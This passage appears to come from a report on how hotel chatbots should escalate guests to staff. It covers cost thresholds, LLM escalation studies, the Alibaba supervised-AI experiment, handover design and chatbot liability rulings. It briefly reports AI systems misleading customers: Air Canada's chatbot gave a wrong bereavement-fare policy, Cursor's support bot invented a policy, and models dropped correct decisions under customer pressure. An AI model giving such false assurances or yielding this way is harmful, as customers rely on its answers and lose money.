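The model should be able to add an escalation but never cancel one. Unlike a counter, a model may change its decision under pressure from a guest. When *XYEval* gave simulated airline customers a misleading idea about how to solve their problem, the scores of three Gemini models fell by 48% to 53%. With customers who kept insisting, instructing the models to expect this and defend their reasoning limited the fall to between 16% and 29%. Better prompts help, but not enough to protect a rule that must always hold.

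Fixed rules can also escalate cases that don't need a person, which wastes staff time. For ordinary questions, the hotel should weigh the time spent on escalation against the errors it prevents.

### Calculating the threshold

Suppose the software's answer has probability *p* of being right, an error costs *c*, and it costs *h* to have a person handle the case. If the software acts alone, the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *c*. Escalating costs *h*. Escalation is cheaper when *h* is less than (1 − *p*) × *c*, which means when

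*p* < 1 − *h*/*c*.

*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) proves that no other threshold has a lower expected cost, as long as the software's estimate of *p* is accurate. The table uses a handling cost of €6, and its last column also allows for human error.

| Error | Cost of the error | Escalate below | If staff are wrong 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong parking answer | €8 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
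| Wrong decision on a small refund | €40 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Wrong room for a guest with access needs | €600 | 0.99 | 0.94 |

Suppose the software has an 80% chance of being right on each of 100 refund decisions. If it decides them all alone, it will make about 20 errors at €40 each, for a total of €800, while escalating them all costs €600. If the chance is 90%, the errors cost about €400, so letting the software decide is cheaper than escalating.

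If staff get 5% of the cases wrong, escalating the 100 refund decisions also produces five errors, which cost €200 in total. That brings the total cost to €800, the same as letting the software act at 80%. In general, the hotel subtracts the staff's error rate from the threshold. This assumes that a person's mistake costs as much as the software's, and that the 5% applies to the cases the software escalates, which are probably harder than average. If staff get 15% of those wrong, the threshold for refunds is 0.70.

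*READY or Not* (2026), on deploying AI agents in companies, also chooses its threshold under a stated assumption about the human reviewers. It then aims for reliability five percentage points above the required level, because a threshold often does worse on new cases than on the sample used to choose it.

The €8 row looks strange because it implies that the software should answer a parking question even if it has only a 30% chance of being right. This follows if the only choices are to answer or pay €6, but the hotel could also correct its parking information, or the chatbot could say that it doesn't know and give the front desk's number.

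The hotel also has to count the guest's losses. If the software wrongly refuses a guest €40, the hotel is €40 better off until she complains, so a calculation based only on the hotel's accounts would treat the error as a saving. The handling cost should include the guest's wait too. If waiting at midnight is as bad for her as losing €10, escalation costs €16 and the threshold for refunds falls to 0.60. Shortening the wait is the better remedy, since a lower threshold means more wrong answers for guests at night.

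Reserved topics should stay out of this calculation. A hotel can't put a credible price on a missed gas leak, and it will never see enough gas leak reports to measure the software's accuracy on them. Even 300 correct answers in a row would only show, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below about 1%.

### What "Act or Escalate?" found

The formula is useful only if software applies something like it. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight language models, and one task was to predict hotel cancellations. The model read a description of a booking from a set of 119,390, such as two adults staying five nights in July 2017 with two special requests, and predicted whether the guest would keep or cancel it. The other main tasks concerned loan approvals, toxic comments and film preferences.

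Most prompts also gave the accuracy of a simple statistical rule for cases of that kind. The model made a prediction, then had to either act on it or escalate to a person. The researchers varied the accuracy figure and found what they call each model's implicit threshold, the level at which it escalated half the time.

The thresholds ranged from 53% for GPT-5-mini to over 100% for two models, meaning their fitted lines stayed above half even at perfect accuracy. A model's size or maker didn't predict its threshold. GPT-5-nano, from the same family as GPT-5-mini, had a threshold of 91%.

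These prompts gave no costs, so none of the thresholds is wrong in itself, but each would be expensive if applied to the wrong decisions. A model that behaves like GPT-5-mini would usually act on a €40 refund decision with a 70% chance of being right, at an expected cost of €12, even though asking a person costs €6. One that behaves like GPT-5-nano would often send staff a parking question it had an 80% chance of answering correctly, paying €6 to avoid an expected loss of €1.60.

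The models also tended to overestimate their own accuracy. The researchers removed the accuracy figure, measured how often each model escalated, and calculated what accuracy would have produced the same behaviour. This implied accuracy was higher than the model's real accuracy in 201 of 304 combinations of model and type of case (66%). The measure is indirect, since a model could also escalate less for reasons unrelated to confidence. Averages can also hide errors. GPT-5-mini's implied accuracy was close to its real accuracy overall (80% against 78%), but it was 38 points too low on one group of cases and 27 points too high on another. A hotel should therefore check refund, accessibility and parking cases separately.

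The researchers then tried to improve the decisions by telling the models that an error was four times as bad as an escalation, which makes 75% confidence the best threshold for acting. They also let the models reason longer. The table shows how often two models chose correctly between acting and escalating.

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No costs, little or no reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
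| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Fine-tuning, which means training a model further on examples, had the largest effect. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B to read the accuracy figure, multiply the error rate by the cost and compare the results. It then chose correctly almost every time, including on the film task, which wasn't in its training data. When they removed the accuracy figure, its score on the hotel task fell to 84.7%. The model still did the arithmetic correctly, but it used a made-up accuracy figure.

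This makes fine-tuning less attractive for a hotel than the near-perfect score suggests. A hotel with a reliable accuracy figure can compare it with the threshold in one line of code. It is harder to find out how often the software is right about each kind of question. Fine-tuning doesn't provide that information, and the experiment mostly supplied it in the prompt.

The tasks were also simpler than a conversation with a guest. Every prediction had two possible answers and the costs were fixed, whereas a chatbot can choose among many replies, ask a question, or give a partly correct answer. Predicting cancellations is closer to revenue management than to answering a complaint. The study is good evidence that models differ widely in when they escalate, so a hotel should measure this before launch and again whenever its supplier changes the model. It doesn't show how often a hotel chatbot would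 miss a guest who needs help.

### Systems already in use

*Evidence-in-the-Loop* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer service system from Shenzhen in which a language model reads the conversation and can propose a handover to a person, but ordinary code makes the final decision. The code applies fixed rules to stored counts of the customer's earlier requests for a person and of the clarifying questions the system has asked. These rules also limit how many questions the model can ask.

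A hotel would need to change two things in this design. First, the rules can block a proposed handover, which is reasonable when the only reason for it is low model confidence, but not when the guest has asked for a person. Second, the counts restart when the subject changes, so if a guest asks about the heating, then the wifi, then the heating again, the count might start again from zero. The hotel should keep a separate count for each problem. The researchers report that reviewers judged 89.5% of sampled sessions accurate, compared with 79% for the older system. However, they haven't finished labelling the data needed to measure how often the new system hands over correctly.

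At NatWest, a separate language model detects customers who want to end the chat or seem vulnerable, and directs them to another channel, such as a specialist team's phone line. Atreya and colleagues report precision and recall above 90% for this model. That recall means it misses fewer than ten of every 100 customers who need a handover, and that precision means more than 90 of every 100 handovers it makes are necessary.

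The bank measured this with a set of trigger phrases. A language model should handle new wordings better than the keyword lists in the health-care test, but the published results don't show how much better. Precision will also fall if real handovers are rarer than in the test. For example, if half the test messages needed a handover and both figures were exactly 90%, the detector would have flagged one in ten of the messages that didn't need one. At that rate, in an hour with 600 messages, of which six need a handover, it would catch five or six and raise about 59 false alarms.

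### Tests of travel and booking software

Travel is a common subject for tests of AI agents, but most of the tests described here give little or no separate credit for correctly transferring a customer to a person. In the airline part of τ²-bench, a typical example, an AI agent succeeds if the reservation database ends in exactly the right state and the customer has received every required fact (*AppSci-Bench*, 2026). *AppSci-Bench* reuses 50 of these cases and also records whether the agent followed the airline's policy, but doesn't count this toward the score. When the booking should stay unchanged, an agent that explains the refusal and then transfers the customer unnecessarily can score the same as one that explains it without transferring them.

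In *EVA-Bench*, Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues (2026) use a similar database check for phone assistants, in 213 scenarios that include changes to flights. They also judge separately whether the assistant followed its instructions. This could catch a wrong transfer, but would group it with every other kind of lapse. *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026) simulates angry customers of hotels, airlines, restaurants and shops. A hotel could adapt these simulated complaints to test its own escalation triggers.

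The closest thing to a score for transfers comes from *AutoMetrics* (2025), which generates ways of grading AI systems automatically. For an airline assistant, it produced a scale for "escalation appropriateness" that gives the lowest mark to an assistant that never transfers a customer when it reaches the limits of its policy, and a middling mark to one that usually does but also transfers people over minor issues. A hotel that adopts this scale should add a rule that transferring a guest who asked for a person is never a mistake, however minor the question.

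## What happens when staff take over from a failing chatbot

Escalating a case to a person helps the guest only if that person can fix what has gone wrong. The best evidence on this comes from *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, the Alibaba experiment mentioned earlier for its finding that frustration is a late signal. The experiment took place in online shopping, not hotels, but the customers had real problems and Alibaba randomly chose which staff would work with the AI.

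### The Alibaba experiment

Alibaba runs Taobao, a Chinese online marketplace whose customer service workers answer chats from home. The experiment covered 647 of these workers and 680,676 chats in August 2024. For the first two weeks, people answered all the chats. From 15 to 31 August, 302 of the workers supervised an AI agent while still handling most chats themselves, and the other 345 kept answering all their chats themselves. The researchers compared how much each group's results changed between the two periods.

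The AI handled only standardised problems, which made up about 6% of all chats and often concerned payments. A supervisor could watch each of these chats on a screen and take over at any point. Workers had about three chats open at once, so they couldn't watch everything. Alibaba also ran two monitoring programs, one that checked for frustration and one that checked for requests beyond the AI's abilities. An alert from either program passed the chat to the supervisor, who then had to finish it.

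The researchers report that the average duration of chats given to the AI fell by 16.8%. That figure is a difference in logarithms, equivalent to a fall of about 15.5%. Customer ratings fell by 0.412 points on a five-point scale.

Repeat contacts, in which customers wrote again about the same problem within seven days, rose by an estimated 2.3 percentage points. This rise was not statistically significant, so the true change could be zero. When the researchers analysed the same data by the hour instead of by the day, the rise was 2.5 points and statistically significant. A small increase therefore seems more likely than none.

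### How the takeovers turned out

The researchers then looked at 11,069 chats that the AI had started under supervision. They paired each one with a similar chat that a worker in the other group had handled from the beginning. The table compares the supervised chats with their pairs, with the durations converted from logarithms.

| What happened | Chats | Duration | Repeat contacts | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
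| Technical escalation: the request went beyond the AI's abilities | 4,879 (44.1%) | 21% longer | No clear change | No clear change |
| Emotional escalation: the software detected frustration or doubt | 954 (8.6%) | 50% longer | 6 points higher | 0.928 lower |
| The supervisor took over before any alert | 1,362 (12.3%) | 10% longer | 3.2 points lower (weak evidence) | 0.524 lower |
| No escalation | 3,874 (35.0%) | 48% shorter | No clear change | 0.858 lower |

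Technical takeovers took extra time but preserved quality. In one example, a customer had paid 653 but was refunded only 598. The AI apologised, checked the order and said there was no problem with the refund. The worker who took over found that the refund had left out a service fee and refunded the rest, and the customer thanked her.

Takeovers of emotional chats went much worse. They took 50% longer than chats a person handled throughout, and six more customers in every hundred came back with the same problem.

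The last row matters more for the overall result, although nobody took over those chats. Multiplying each fall in ratings by that row's share of chats gives a total fall of about 0.45 points, close to the 0.412 measured across the whole experiment. Chats without escalation account for 0.30 of it, or about two-thirds, and emotional escalations for only 0.08. A hotel that measured containment would count every chat in the last row as a success.

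Because repeat contacts didn't rise in those chats, the researchers suspect that the AI solved customers' problems but that customers disliked how it wrote. This is reasonable, but they didn't test it, and customers who give up don't make repeat contacts either.

### Did staff try less hard?

The researchers attribute the poor emotional takeovers to workers being alerted too late. A customer and the AI go back and forth without getting anywhere, and the alert comes only once the customer is openly annoyed. The worker who takes over thinks the chat is beyond saving and makes less effort, so the customer leaves unhappy and often has to write again.

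There is good evidence that workers took over later in emotional escalations than in technical ones. Workers took part in 43% of the rounds in a chat (a round is one exchange of messages) after an emotional escalation, compared with 65% after a technical one. Combined with the average number of rounds workers handled, these percentages imply that the AI had already handled about seven rounds before an emotional takeover and about three before a technical one.

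The evidence that workers put less effort into emotional escalations is weaker. They sent an average of 8.9 messages after these and 10.0 after technical ones, and took 21 seconds to reply instead of 20. A language model used to score the transcripts rated workers as proactive in 44% of emotional takeovers and 57% of technical ones. Its scores for seeking information and offering solutions were slightly lower in emotional takeovers, but its scores for empathy were about the same. These differences are in the expected direction, but most look too small to explain a fall of almost a full point in ratings.

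Nobody asked the workers whether they thought the chats were hopeless. They may have sent fewer messages because the AI had already collected the order number, or because an annoyed customer had stopped answering. Pay may also have contributed. For ordinary chats, Alibaba multiplied workers' pay by a quality bonus, but pay for the AI's chats reportedly depended only on their number. That gave workers little financial reason to spend ten minutes calming someone down. Technical takeovers were paid the same way, so pay can't be the whole explanation, but it would matter most in the chats that needed the most patience.

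#### Why the comparison may exaggerate the harm

Workers were randomly assigned to have the AI, so the overall fall of 0.412 is good evidence of an effect. But whether and how a chat escalated was not random. The study tried to correct for this by pairing chats that had the same kind of problem, similar customers and workers, and similar annoyance and urgency in the first message. Customers in emotional escalations had not started out especially angry. Their opening messages scored 1.73 on a five-point scale of negative feeling, compared with 1.84 in technical escalations.

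But the pairing used only what was known at the start. Suppose 100 customers open with the same polite question about a failed payment, and ten of them have a problem that nobody can fix. Under the AI, those ten get angry and become the emotional escalations. They are paired with similar chats that people handled, and only about one in ten of those chats has an unfixable problem. These takeovers would then look bad even if the staff had done everything right. The true harm from taking over late is probably smaller than 0.928 points.

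For chats without an escalation, the bias should be in the opposite direction. These chats went smoothly enough that neither the software nor the supervisor stepped in, yet their ratings were still 0.858 lower. Harder chats would probably have received even lower ratings if nobody had stepped in.

The comparison between supervisor-started and emotional takeovers also needs care. Only 418 chats in the supervisor-started comparison and 446 in the emotional one had ratings, including the paired chats. If the two comparisons are treated as independent, their rating effects differ by 0.40 points, give or take 0.50, which could be due to chance. The difference in repeat contacts is clearer, at 9.2 percentage points, give or take 5.5. This still doesn't prove that acting early helped, because supervisors may have picked the chats they thought they could save.

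A better test would vary the timing at random, for example by triggering the frustration alert sooner in half of the chats. Even without such a test, a hotel has good reason to step in early, because doing so may avoid a bad conversation and at worst wastes a few minutes of staff time.

### Dedicated supervisors or mixed roles

All the supervisors at Alibaba watched the AI's chats while also handling their own. This arrangement seems to have helped the customers whose chats the AI never touched. Ratings for those chats rose by 0.091 points, and their duration fell by about 1.8%. The researchers think workers had more attention to spare because the AI had taken over some of their work. Workers did switch away from these chats a little less often and spent about six seconds less away from each one, a small change from an average of more than 200 seconds.

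Ratings across all chats didn't change significantly, because the AI took so few that a small gain on the rest offset a large loss on the chats it handled. If both effects stayed the same, they would cancel out when the AI had about 18% of the chats. At 40%, the average rating would fall by about 0.11 points. The effects would surely change as the AI took on more work, but a harmless trial on a few chats doesn't show that the chatbot would be harmless if it handled most of them.

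The alternative is to have some staff do nothing but supervise. The researchers expect that these staff would notice trouble sooner and take over more willingly, but would lose touch with ordinary customer problems and wear themselves out by spending whole shifts with people the chatbot has already annoyed. No group in the experiment worked this way, so it did not test these predictions.

Mixed supervisors caught some problems themselves, starting 1,362 of the 7,195 takeovers (about one in five) before the software raised an alert. They might have caught more if they had handled fewer chats of their own.

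For a hotel group with a support desk, a sensible compromise is to have staff alternate between supervising the chatbot and other guest work. This should keep much of the attention a dedicated supervisor would give without anyone supervising all day, although nobody has tested it at Alibaba. A small hotel with one receptionist at night can't do this, so it depends more on early alerts.

### Experiments on recovery in hotels and travel

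Hospitality research has mostly studied the problem from the guest's side. Many of the experiments test who should attempt "service recovery", the effort to put things right after a failure. At Alibaba, by contrast, a person stepped in halfway through a conversation that was already going badly.

*Who did what and when?* reports two experiments comparing recovery by a chatbot and by an employee. Customers were less satisfied and less willing to return when the chatbot handled the recovery. The difference was larger for symbolic recovery, such as an apology, than for economic recovery, such as money back, but the difference for symbolic recovery shrank when the chatbot acted immediately. If the finding holds in practice, a hotel could let software refund a duplicate parking charge but should have a person apologise for a ruined anniversary dinner.

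*When Robots Say Sorry* (2026), from the University of Central Florida, reports a test of a similar idea with robots. The researchers recruited 311 people online and randomly assigned them to six imagined situations that varied who apologised and how. They had proposed that robots would be better suited to economic apologies and people to social ones.

The closest parallel to a takeover is in *To Err Is Human(-oid)*, by Choi, Mattila and Bolton. They found that help from a person reduced customers' dissatisfaction after a robot that didn't look human had failed to put things right. Robots that looked human could repair some of the damage themselves with a sincere apology or an explanation. Choi and colleagues attribute this to warmth. In their 96-person pilot study, participants who saw pictures of a humanlike robot rated its warmth at 4.54, compared with 3.36 for a machinelike one, but competence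 ratings were about the same. The experiments didn't test chatbots, but a text chatbot has no face, so it may be closer to the machinelike robot, which needed a person's help.

Other hotel experiments are less useful here. *Human vs. robot service provider agents in service failures* (Huang and Lo, 2025) varied whether a person, a humanlike robot or a machinelike robot caused the failure, and whether the failure concerned the service itself or how the guest was treated. It can show whom guests forgive, but not how well a staff takeover works.

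Participants in *Understanding consumer reactions to chatbot service failures* took part in a conversation instead of imagining one. The study was a "Wizard-of-Oz" experiment, in which a hidden person plays the part of the software. Failures did less damage to participants' opinions of the service when they dealt with a human agent. This supports using people for difficult cases, but the experiment compared two kinds of agent and didn't test a transfer between them.

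#### When to mention that a person is available

In *Chatbots and service failure* (2022), a study of 145 people that wasn't about hotels, telling customers late in a failed chat that an employee was available made them more aggressive. A guest who had spent ten minutes rewording her question would learn only then that she hadn't needed to. *Chatbots cost-effective but can create customer fury*, an article about the study from the Australian university QUT, advises companies to mention the option early, before the chatbot fails.

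The study used a different method and also supports the researchers' view of what went wrong at Alibaba. It suggests that the "Talk to a person" button recommended earlier does some good even for guests who never press it, because they know from the start that they can.

#### Whether the chatbot should sympathise first

Evidence is mixed on whether a chatbot should express sympathy before it hands a guest over to staff. Fan, Han and Wang (2024), in *Aligning (In)Congruent Chatbot–Employee Empathic Responses with Service-Recovery Contexts for Customer Retention*, combined a survey, an experiment and field data from hotel guests. They found that hotels kept more customers when the chatbot and the employee showed similar levels of empathy, especially when both levels were high. An example of a mismatch would be a chatbot that expresses sympathy followed by a receptionist who asks only for the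 booking number.

By contrast, the University of South Florida's *When an empathetic chatbot can make things worse* (2026) describes three experiments in which a chatbot's sympathy after a failure could backfire because customers found it intrusive. *When customers know it's AI* reports a similar problem in food delivery. Participants judged identical replies to complaints, some labelled as coming from AI. They thought the AI competent in routine cases but found its sympathy inauthentic in emotional ones, particularly after learning that it was AI.

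Disclosure may explain part of the disagreement. Fan and colleagues found that matching the two levels of empathy made less difference when guests knew they were talking to a chatbot. Hotels in the EU have to make sure that guests know, so they should expect the smaller benefit. It is safer for the chatbot to state the problem correctly and say who is coming, without claiming to feel anything, and for the employee to offer sympathy. For example, the chatbot could write, "Your heating is off and the reset didn't work. Ana from reception is joining this chat."

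### What guests write after real stays

Reviews show how guests judge failures they experienced, but can't show what would have happened with a different response. Jie Yu of EHL Hospitality Business School in Switzerland analyzed more than 2,000 hotel reviews about technology, as she describes in Hospitality Net's *When Technology Turns from Ally to Adversary in Hospitality*. The average rating was 3.6 out of 5, but when guests mentioned system failures, website errors or computer faults, the rating was usually between 1 and 2.

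One guest's room key kept failing because of a software problem. The guest went to reception three times and waited more than half an hour to get into the room. Another guest complained of being charged over €1,300 despite having paid in advance. The hotel blamed a system error, but the guest still had to pay.

In both cases the guest reached a person, and it didn't help. Yu concludes that failures do more damage when staff lack the skills, tools or resources to fix them. Her evidence doesn't establish how much more, because people who write reviews aren't typical guests, their ratings also reflect other parts of the stay, such as the bed and the breakfast, and she couldn't assign better-equipped staff to some guests for comparison. Few of these failures involved a chatbot, but a guest is in much the same position when a chatbot passes them to a receptionist who has no master key.

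Choi and colleagues describe a different problem at Henn-na Hotel in Japan, where the in-room assistant mistook snoring for requests for help and repeatedly woke guests in the night. The hotel stopped using it after complaints. No takeover procedure would have made up for the disturbance, because guests had already lost sleep by the time anyone could step in.

### What probably applies to hotels

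The advice to take over early probably applies to hotels too, since the Alibaba results and the study of late offers both support it and neither depends on anything specific to shopping. Guests may be even less patient than shoppers because, unlike someone waiting for a refund, a guest locked out of her room can't do other things in the meantime.

The good results of technical takeovers should carry over to hotels only for problems that staff can solve on a screen, such as a wrong date or a double payment. Taobao's workers followed standard procedures and could often fix problems from a keyboard. A remote agent can't open a broken lock, so that case is closer to those in Yu's reviews.

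Hotels shouldn't assume that ratings would fall by the same amount. The figure comes from a 2024 AI system, and newer models may write in a way that guests like better. Some Taobao customers also began to question who was answering them, which should happen less often when a chatbot identifies itself as a chatbot.

Repeat contacts would be a weaker measure in a hotel. A Taobao customer with an unsolved payment problem has good reason to write again within a week, but a guest who spent one cold night in her room and left the next morning may never write again. A hotel that used Alibaba's measure could therefore miss similar failures.

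When staff take over a chat because a guest is upset, they may find it easier to put things right in a hotel, though none of these studies tests this. The average Taobao chat lasted less than eight minutes, and the worker could do little more after it ended. A hotel guest who is furious at midnight may be staying for three more nights, so the manager can apologise in person at breakfast and move her to a better room.

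## Handing over the case: information, authority and staffing

The Taobao worker who corrected the short refund could open the order, see the missing service fee and pay it. A hotel must likewise give its staff the facts of the case and permission to act on them, and make sure someone is free to take the case.

### What the staff member receives

After a good handover, the guest does not have to explain the problem again. *Agentic Metacognition* (2025) proposes software that predicts its own failures and passes on the full conversation, the initial request, any partial results, the state of the task when it failed and a readable explanation of why the software stopped. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, proposes a similar package that keeps the request verbatim. A Chinese national standard in force since September 2026 also calls for companies to pass on information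 during the handover and avoid repeat questions, according to *电商智能客服的承诺算不算数？* (2026), a Beijing Daily article on whether chatbots' promises count.

The staff member who takes over a case should see the guest's request in her own words, her booking, what the software tried, what it promised, why it escalated the case, and the deadline. All of this should fit on one screen, with the conversation underneath, because staff don't have time to read 40 messages while a guest waits on the line.

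Each escalation should include a reason from a short fixed list so that managers can count how often each reason occurs. The *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed standard for work shared between people and AI agents, suggests categories such as insufficient evidence, a policy conflict or a limit on authority. If 40 of 100 handovers in a month cite the authority limit, and staff approve the payment in 38 of those 40, the software's limit is probably too low.

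The screen should also separate what the hotel's systems recorded from what the language model concluded. For instance, the record that the lock last reported at 23:52 should appear apart from the model's guess that the battery is probably flat. *Handoff Debt* (2026), which studies AI coding agents taking over each other's unfinished work, gives an example of this layout. The changed files and the latest test result come first, and the previous agent's notes follow under a separate heading.

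Software companies already sell much of this. Microsoft's Copilot Studio passes on the conversation and relevant data, and Intercom's Fin can add an AI-written summary. But *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) points out that the documentation for these features describes no check that the person receiving the case has understood it. An easy check is for the staff member to begin by describing the problem in one sentence, so that the guest can correct any mistakes.

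### A guest locked out at 1 a.m.

Suppose a small hotel in Porto has no receptionist at night. A regional desk answers for it, and a keyholder lives 25 minutes away. The desk receives this handover:

| Item | Content |
|---|---|
| Guest's words, 01:04 | "Code doesn't work, tried it 3 times. Phone on 4% and my insulin is in the room." |
| Booking | Inês Duarte, room 214, second of three nights, €120 a night, identity checked on arrival |
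| System records | Lock 214 last reported at 23:52. Room 109 is free and its lock is working. |
| What the software tried | Sent a new code at 01:05. The guest wrote at 01:07 that it had failed. |
| What the software promised | "Someone will be at your door within 15 minutes," sent at 01:07 |
| Why it escalated | Door problem unsolved after one attempt; message mentions medicine |
| Deadline | Ring her by 01:10. The promise runs out at 01:22. |
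| Software's guess, unchecked | The lock's battery is flat |

A summary reading "guest unable to access room" would have left out the insulin and the guest's low phone battery, which determine what to do first. The agent should call the guest at once, ask whether she feels unwell and when her next dose is due, and tell her to call 112 if she is in danger. The agent can then send the guest to room 109 to charge her phone, and wake the keyholder.

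The agent also has to correct the promised arrival time. If the keyholder leaves at 01:10, he will arrive at 01:35, and the guest should be told this now rather than find out at 01:22. The hotel can prevent this mistake by letting the chatbot quote only arrival times from the on-call rota.

### What the guest hears, and what happens if nobody answers

At 01:07 the chatbot should write something like, "I'm passing this to our night desk. Someone will ring you by 01:10. If your phone dies, use the white phone by the lift." "An agent will be with you shortly" is much less useful, because the guest can't tell when to stop waiting. The chatbot shouldn't name anyone until that person has taken the case.

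Giving a guest a phone number as a backup is sensible, but it doesn't count as a handover. In their test of escalation rules, Mazza and Levi counted a reply as an escalation if it opened a ticket for a human specialist or told the customer that a person would make contact. They didn't count replies that only gave a number to call. A guest whose phone has 4% battery may manage only one call, and if it reaches a recorded menu, she can't try again.

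Responsibility should pass only when someone accepts the case. Under CHAP, the system reassigns tasks at the end of a shift only after the person taking over accepts them. If the night desk hasn't accepted by 01:10, the software should ring the duty manager, and at 01:13 the next person on the rota. Emergencies need the faster alerts described earlier.

At 01:16 the software should stop waiting and apply a default the hotel chose in advance. For a lockout, it could send the code for room 109, tell the guest that nobody has answered yet, and keep ringing. If the hotel is full, it could offer to reimburse the guest up to €250 for a taxi and a room elsewhere. That is above the software's usual €50 limit, so management has to approve the exception beforehand. The default should favour the guest, because the hotel failed to answer.

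Some cases need an answer from staff but no handover. In an example from CHAP, a customer with two orders asks to cancel "the order" without saying which. The software asks a member of staff to choose from fixed options and uses a default if no reply arrives in time. A hotel could do the same when a guest has two bookings, although asking the guest would usually be better.

### Authority to change the outcome

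A person who can only repeat the policy cannot intervene, even if she can see all the information about the case. The table shows a possible escalation ladder for the invented group of 100 hotels, where the software can already pay up to €50 per booking.

| | Agent | Duty manager | Head office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds and credits per booking | Up to €150 | Up to €1,000 | Any amount |
| A bed for tonight | Any free room in the group | A room at another hotel, and the taxi | Not involved at night |
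| Exceptions to policy | Late checkout; cancellation fees up to €150 | Any exception for one guest, up to €1,000 | Exceptions that affect many guests |
| Promises the chatbot made | Honours them up to €150 | Honours them up to €1,000 | Decides larger ones by the next working day |
| Must respond to the step below | | Within five minutes | Within one working day |

The limits should be based on the cost of fixing the problem, which can be far more than the guest paid. Morgan Lewis' *AI Concierge Services* (2026), a law firm's article about AI that books the wrong trip, lists replacement lodging, ground transport and differences in room rates among the costs a contract should cover, and warns that a last-minute replacement can cost three times the original. If the Porto hotel had no free room at one in the morning and the only room nearby cost €360, plus €25 for a taxi, the guest would need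 €385. An agent who could only refund her €120 would leave her €265 short.

For this reason, nothing that a guest needs tonight should depend on head office. A five-figure injury claim can wait until Monday.

Managers should check the escalation rules against the requests that agents actually escalate. If agents ask duty managers to approve 60 payments in a month and the managers approve 58, the step mostly adds delay. Raising the agents' limit would reduce that delay, but some agents will pay too much and some guests will learn that complaining works. Reviewing a sample of payments each week should catch most of these problems without making everyone else wait.

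### Moffatt v. Air Canada

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the best-known ruling on a chatbot's promises, shows what can happen when a case reaches people who don't put it right. The ruling came from the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims in British Columbia. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that a passenger who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket date, but it linked to a page that said the opposite.

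Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied for the reduction on 17 November. After months of emails, an Air Canada representative who had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer admitted on 8 February 2023 that it contained "misleading words". The representative pointed to the linked page and said the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot. The airline offered Moffatt a $200 coupon but no refund.

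Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot said. The tribunal read this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, called it "a remarkable submission", and held the airline responsible for everything on its website, whether from a page or a chatbot. The airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and Moffatt had no reason to check one part of the site against another. This was negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving wrong information to someone who reasonably relies on it and suffers a loss as a result.

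The tribunal awarded C$650.88 in damages, and interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02. (The prices listed in the decision actually come to C$670.88, so two slips in the addition seem to have cost Moffatt C$20.)

Air Canada's escalation had worked by the usual measures, because a person read the complaint, saw the evidence and agreed that the chatbot was wrong. But the representative didn't pay, and it is unclear from the decision whether they lacked the authority or chose not to. A correct reply on the day Moffatt applied might also have saved part of the fare, because the return flight was the next day and the linked page excluded claims only after travel was complete.

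#### How far the ruling reaches

The Air Canada ruling is a small-claims decision and doesn't bind other courts. The airline relied on its contract terms without producing them, so the tribunal never had to decide whether well-drafted terms would have protected it. In *AI chatbots and corporate liability*, Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha call the reasoning instructive for South Africa but note that no reported case there has tested it. Lawyers at Pinsent Masons expect courts to hold the company that uses a chatbot responsible towards consumers, at least at first. They expect more difficulty when one company develops the tool and others use it along the supply chain. A booking platform's assistant that answers for an independent hotel would be one such case.

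The Air Canada decision seems to be the latest published ruling about a chatbot in travel or lodging. Hospitality Net's *Hotels Are Legally Liable for Their AI's Mistakes* still relied on it in June 2026, and that headline is more certain than one Canadian small-claims decision can justify.

A Chinese court reached the opposite result in January 2026 on different facts. A man asked a general AI app about a university, and it gave him wrong information about a campus, then promised him 100,000 yuan if it was mistaken. He sued the developer for 9,999 yuan and lost. HK01's *中國首例｜AI稱提供錯誤信息可賠10萬 男子提告平台求賠償被駁回* gives the court's reasons, including that the developer hadn't used the model to express its own intentions and that nobody could reasonably rely on such a promise. Mondaq's *Hangzhou "AI Hallucination" Case* reads the ruling broadly, as meaning that an AI's promise can't bind its provider.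 The ruling offers hotels little reassurance, because a hotel puts a chatbot on its website to tell guests about its own rooms and terms, and it is reasonable for a guest to believe the chatbot's answer about parking.

Li Peiran, a judge's assistant at a Beijing court, makes a similar distinction in the Beijing Daily article. An answer from a shop's official chatbot can become part of the contract if it is clear and specific, such as a promise of a full refund for goods damaged in transit. A vague offer to "try to coordinate" doesn't guarantee anything, and a customer who knew or should have known that an answer was wrong can't always hold the seller to it.

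Some companies refuse anyway. *AI客服承诺不实怎么办* (齐, 2026), a People's Daily report, describes complaints to Chinese consumer associations about businesses that disown specific promises by saying "AI answers don't represent the company's position". In one complaint, a used-car platform's assistant told a buyer that the price included the transfer fee, but a salesperson then asked him for another 1,000 yuan.

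#### See, honour or correct

Staff must be able to see every promise the chatbot has made to a guest, and then either honour it or correct it promptly. The choice depends mainly on whether the guest has already acted on the promise. If she has driven to the hotel because the chatbot promised free parking, and a garage costs €20 a night for three nights, the agent should pay the €60. If she arrives next month, the agent can tell her today that there is no parking and let her cancel without a fee. If the chatbot offered her a free year in the penthouse, the mistake is obvious and an apology is enough.

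The same wrong answer has usually gone to other guests. Once an agent confirms the parking mistake, someone should search the log for everyone who received it, perhaps 35 people, and write to those who haven't arrived. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) describes a similar public correction from April 2025, when the support bot at Cursor, which makes software for programmers, invented a policy and a co-founder had to disown it.

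All of this depends on keeping records of the conversations. New York City proposed a rule in October 2026 that would make businesses keep records of automated interactions for three years, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs*. A hotel needs to keep them at least until the guest has stayed and had time to complain, which can easily be more than a year after booking.

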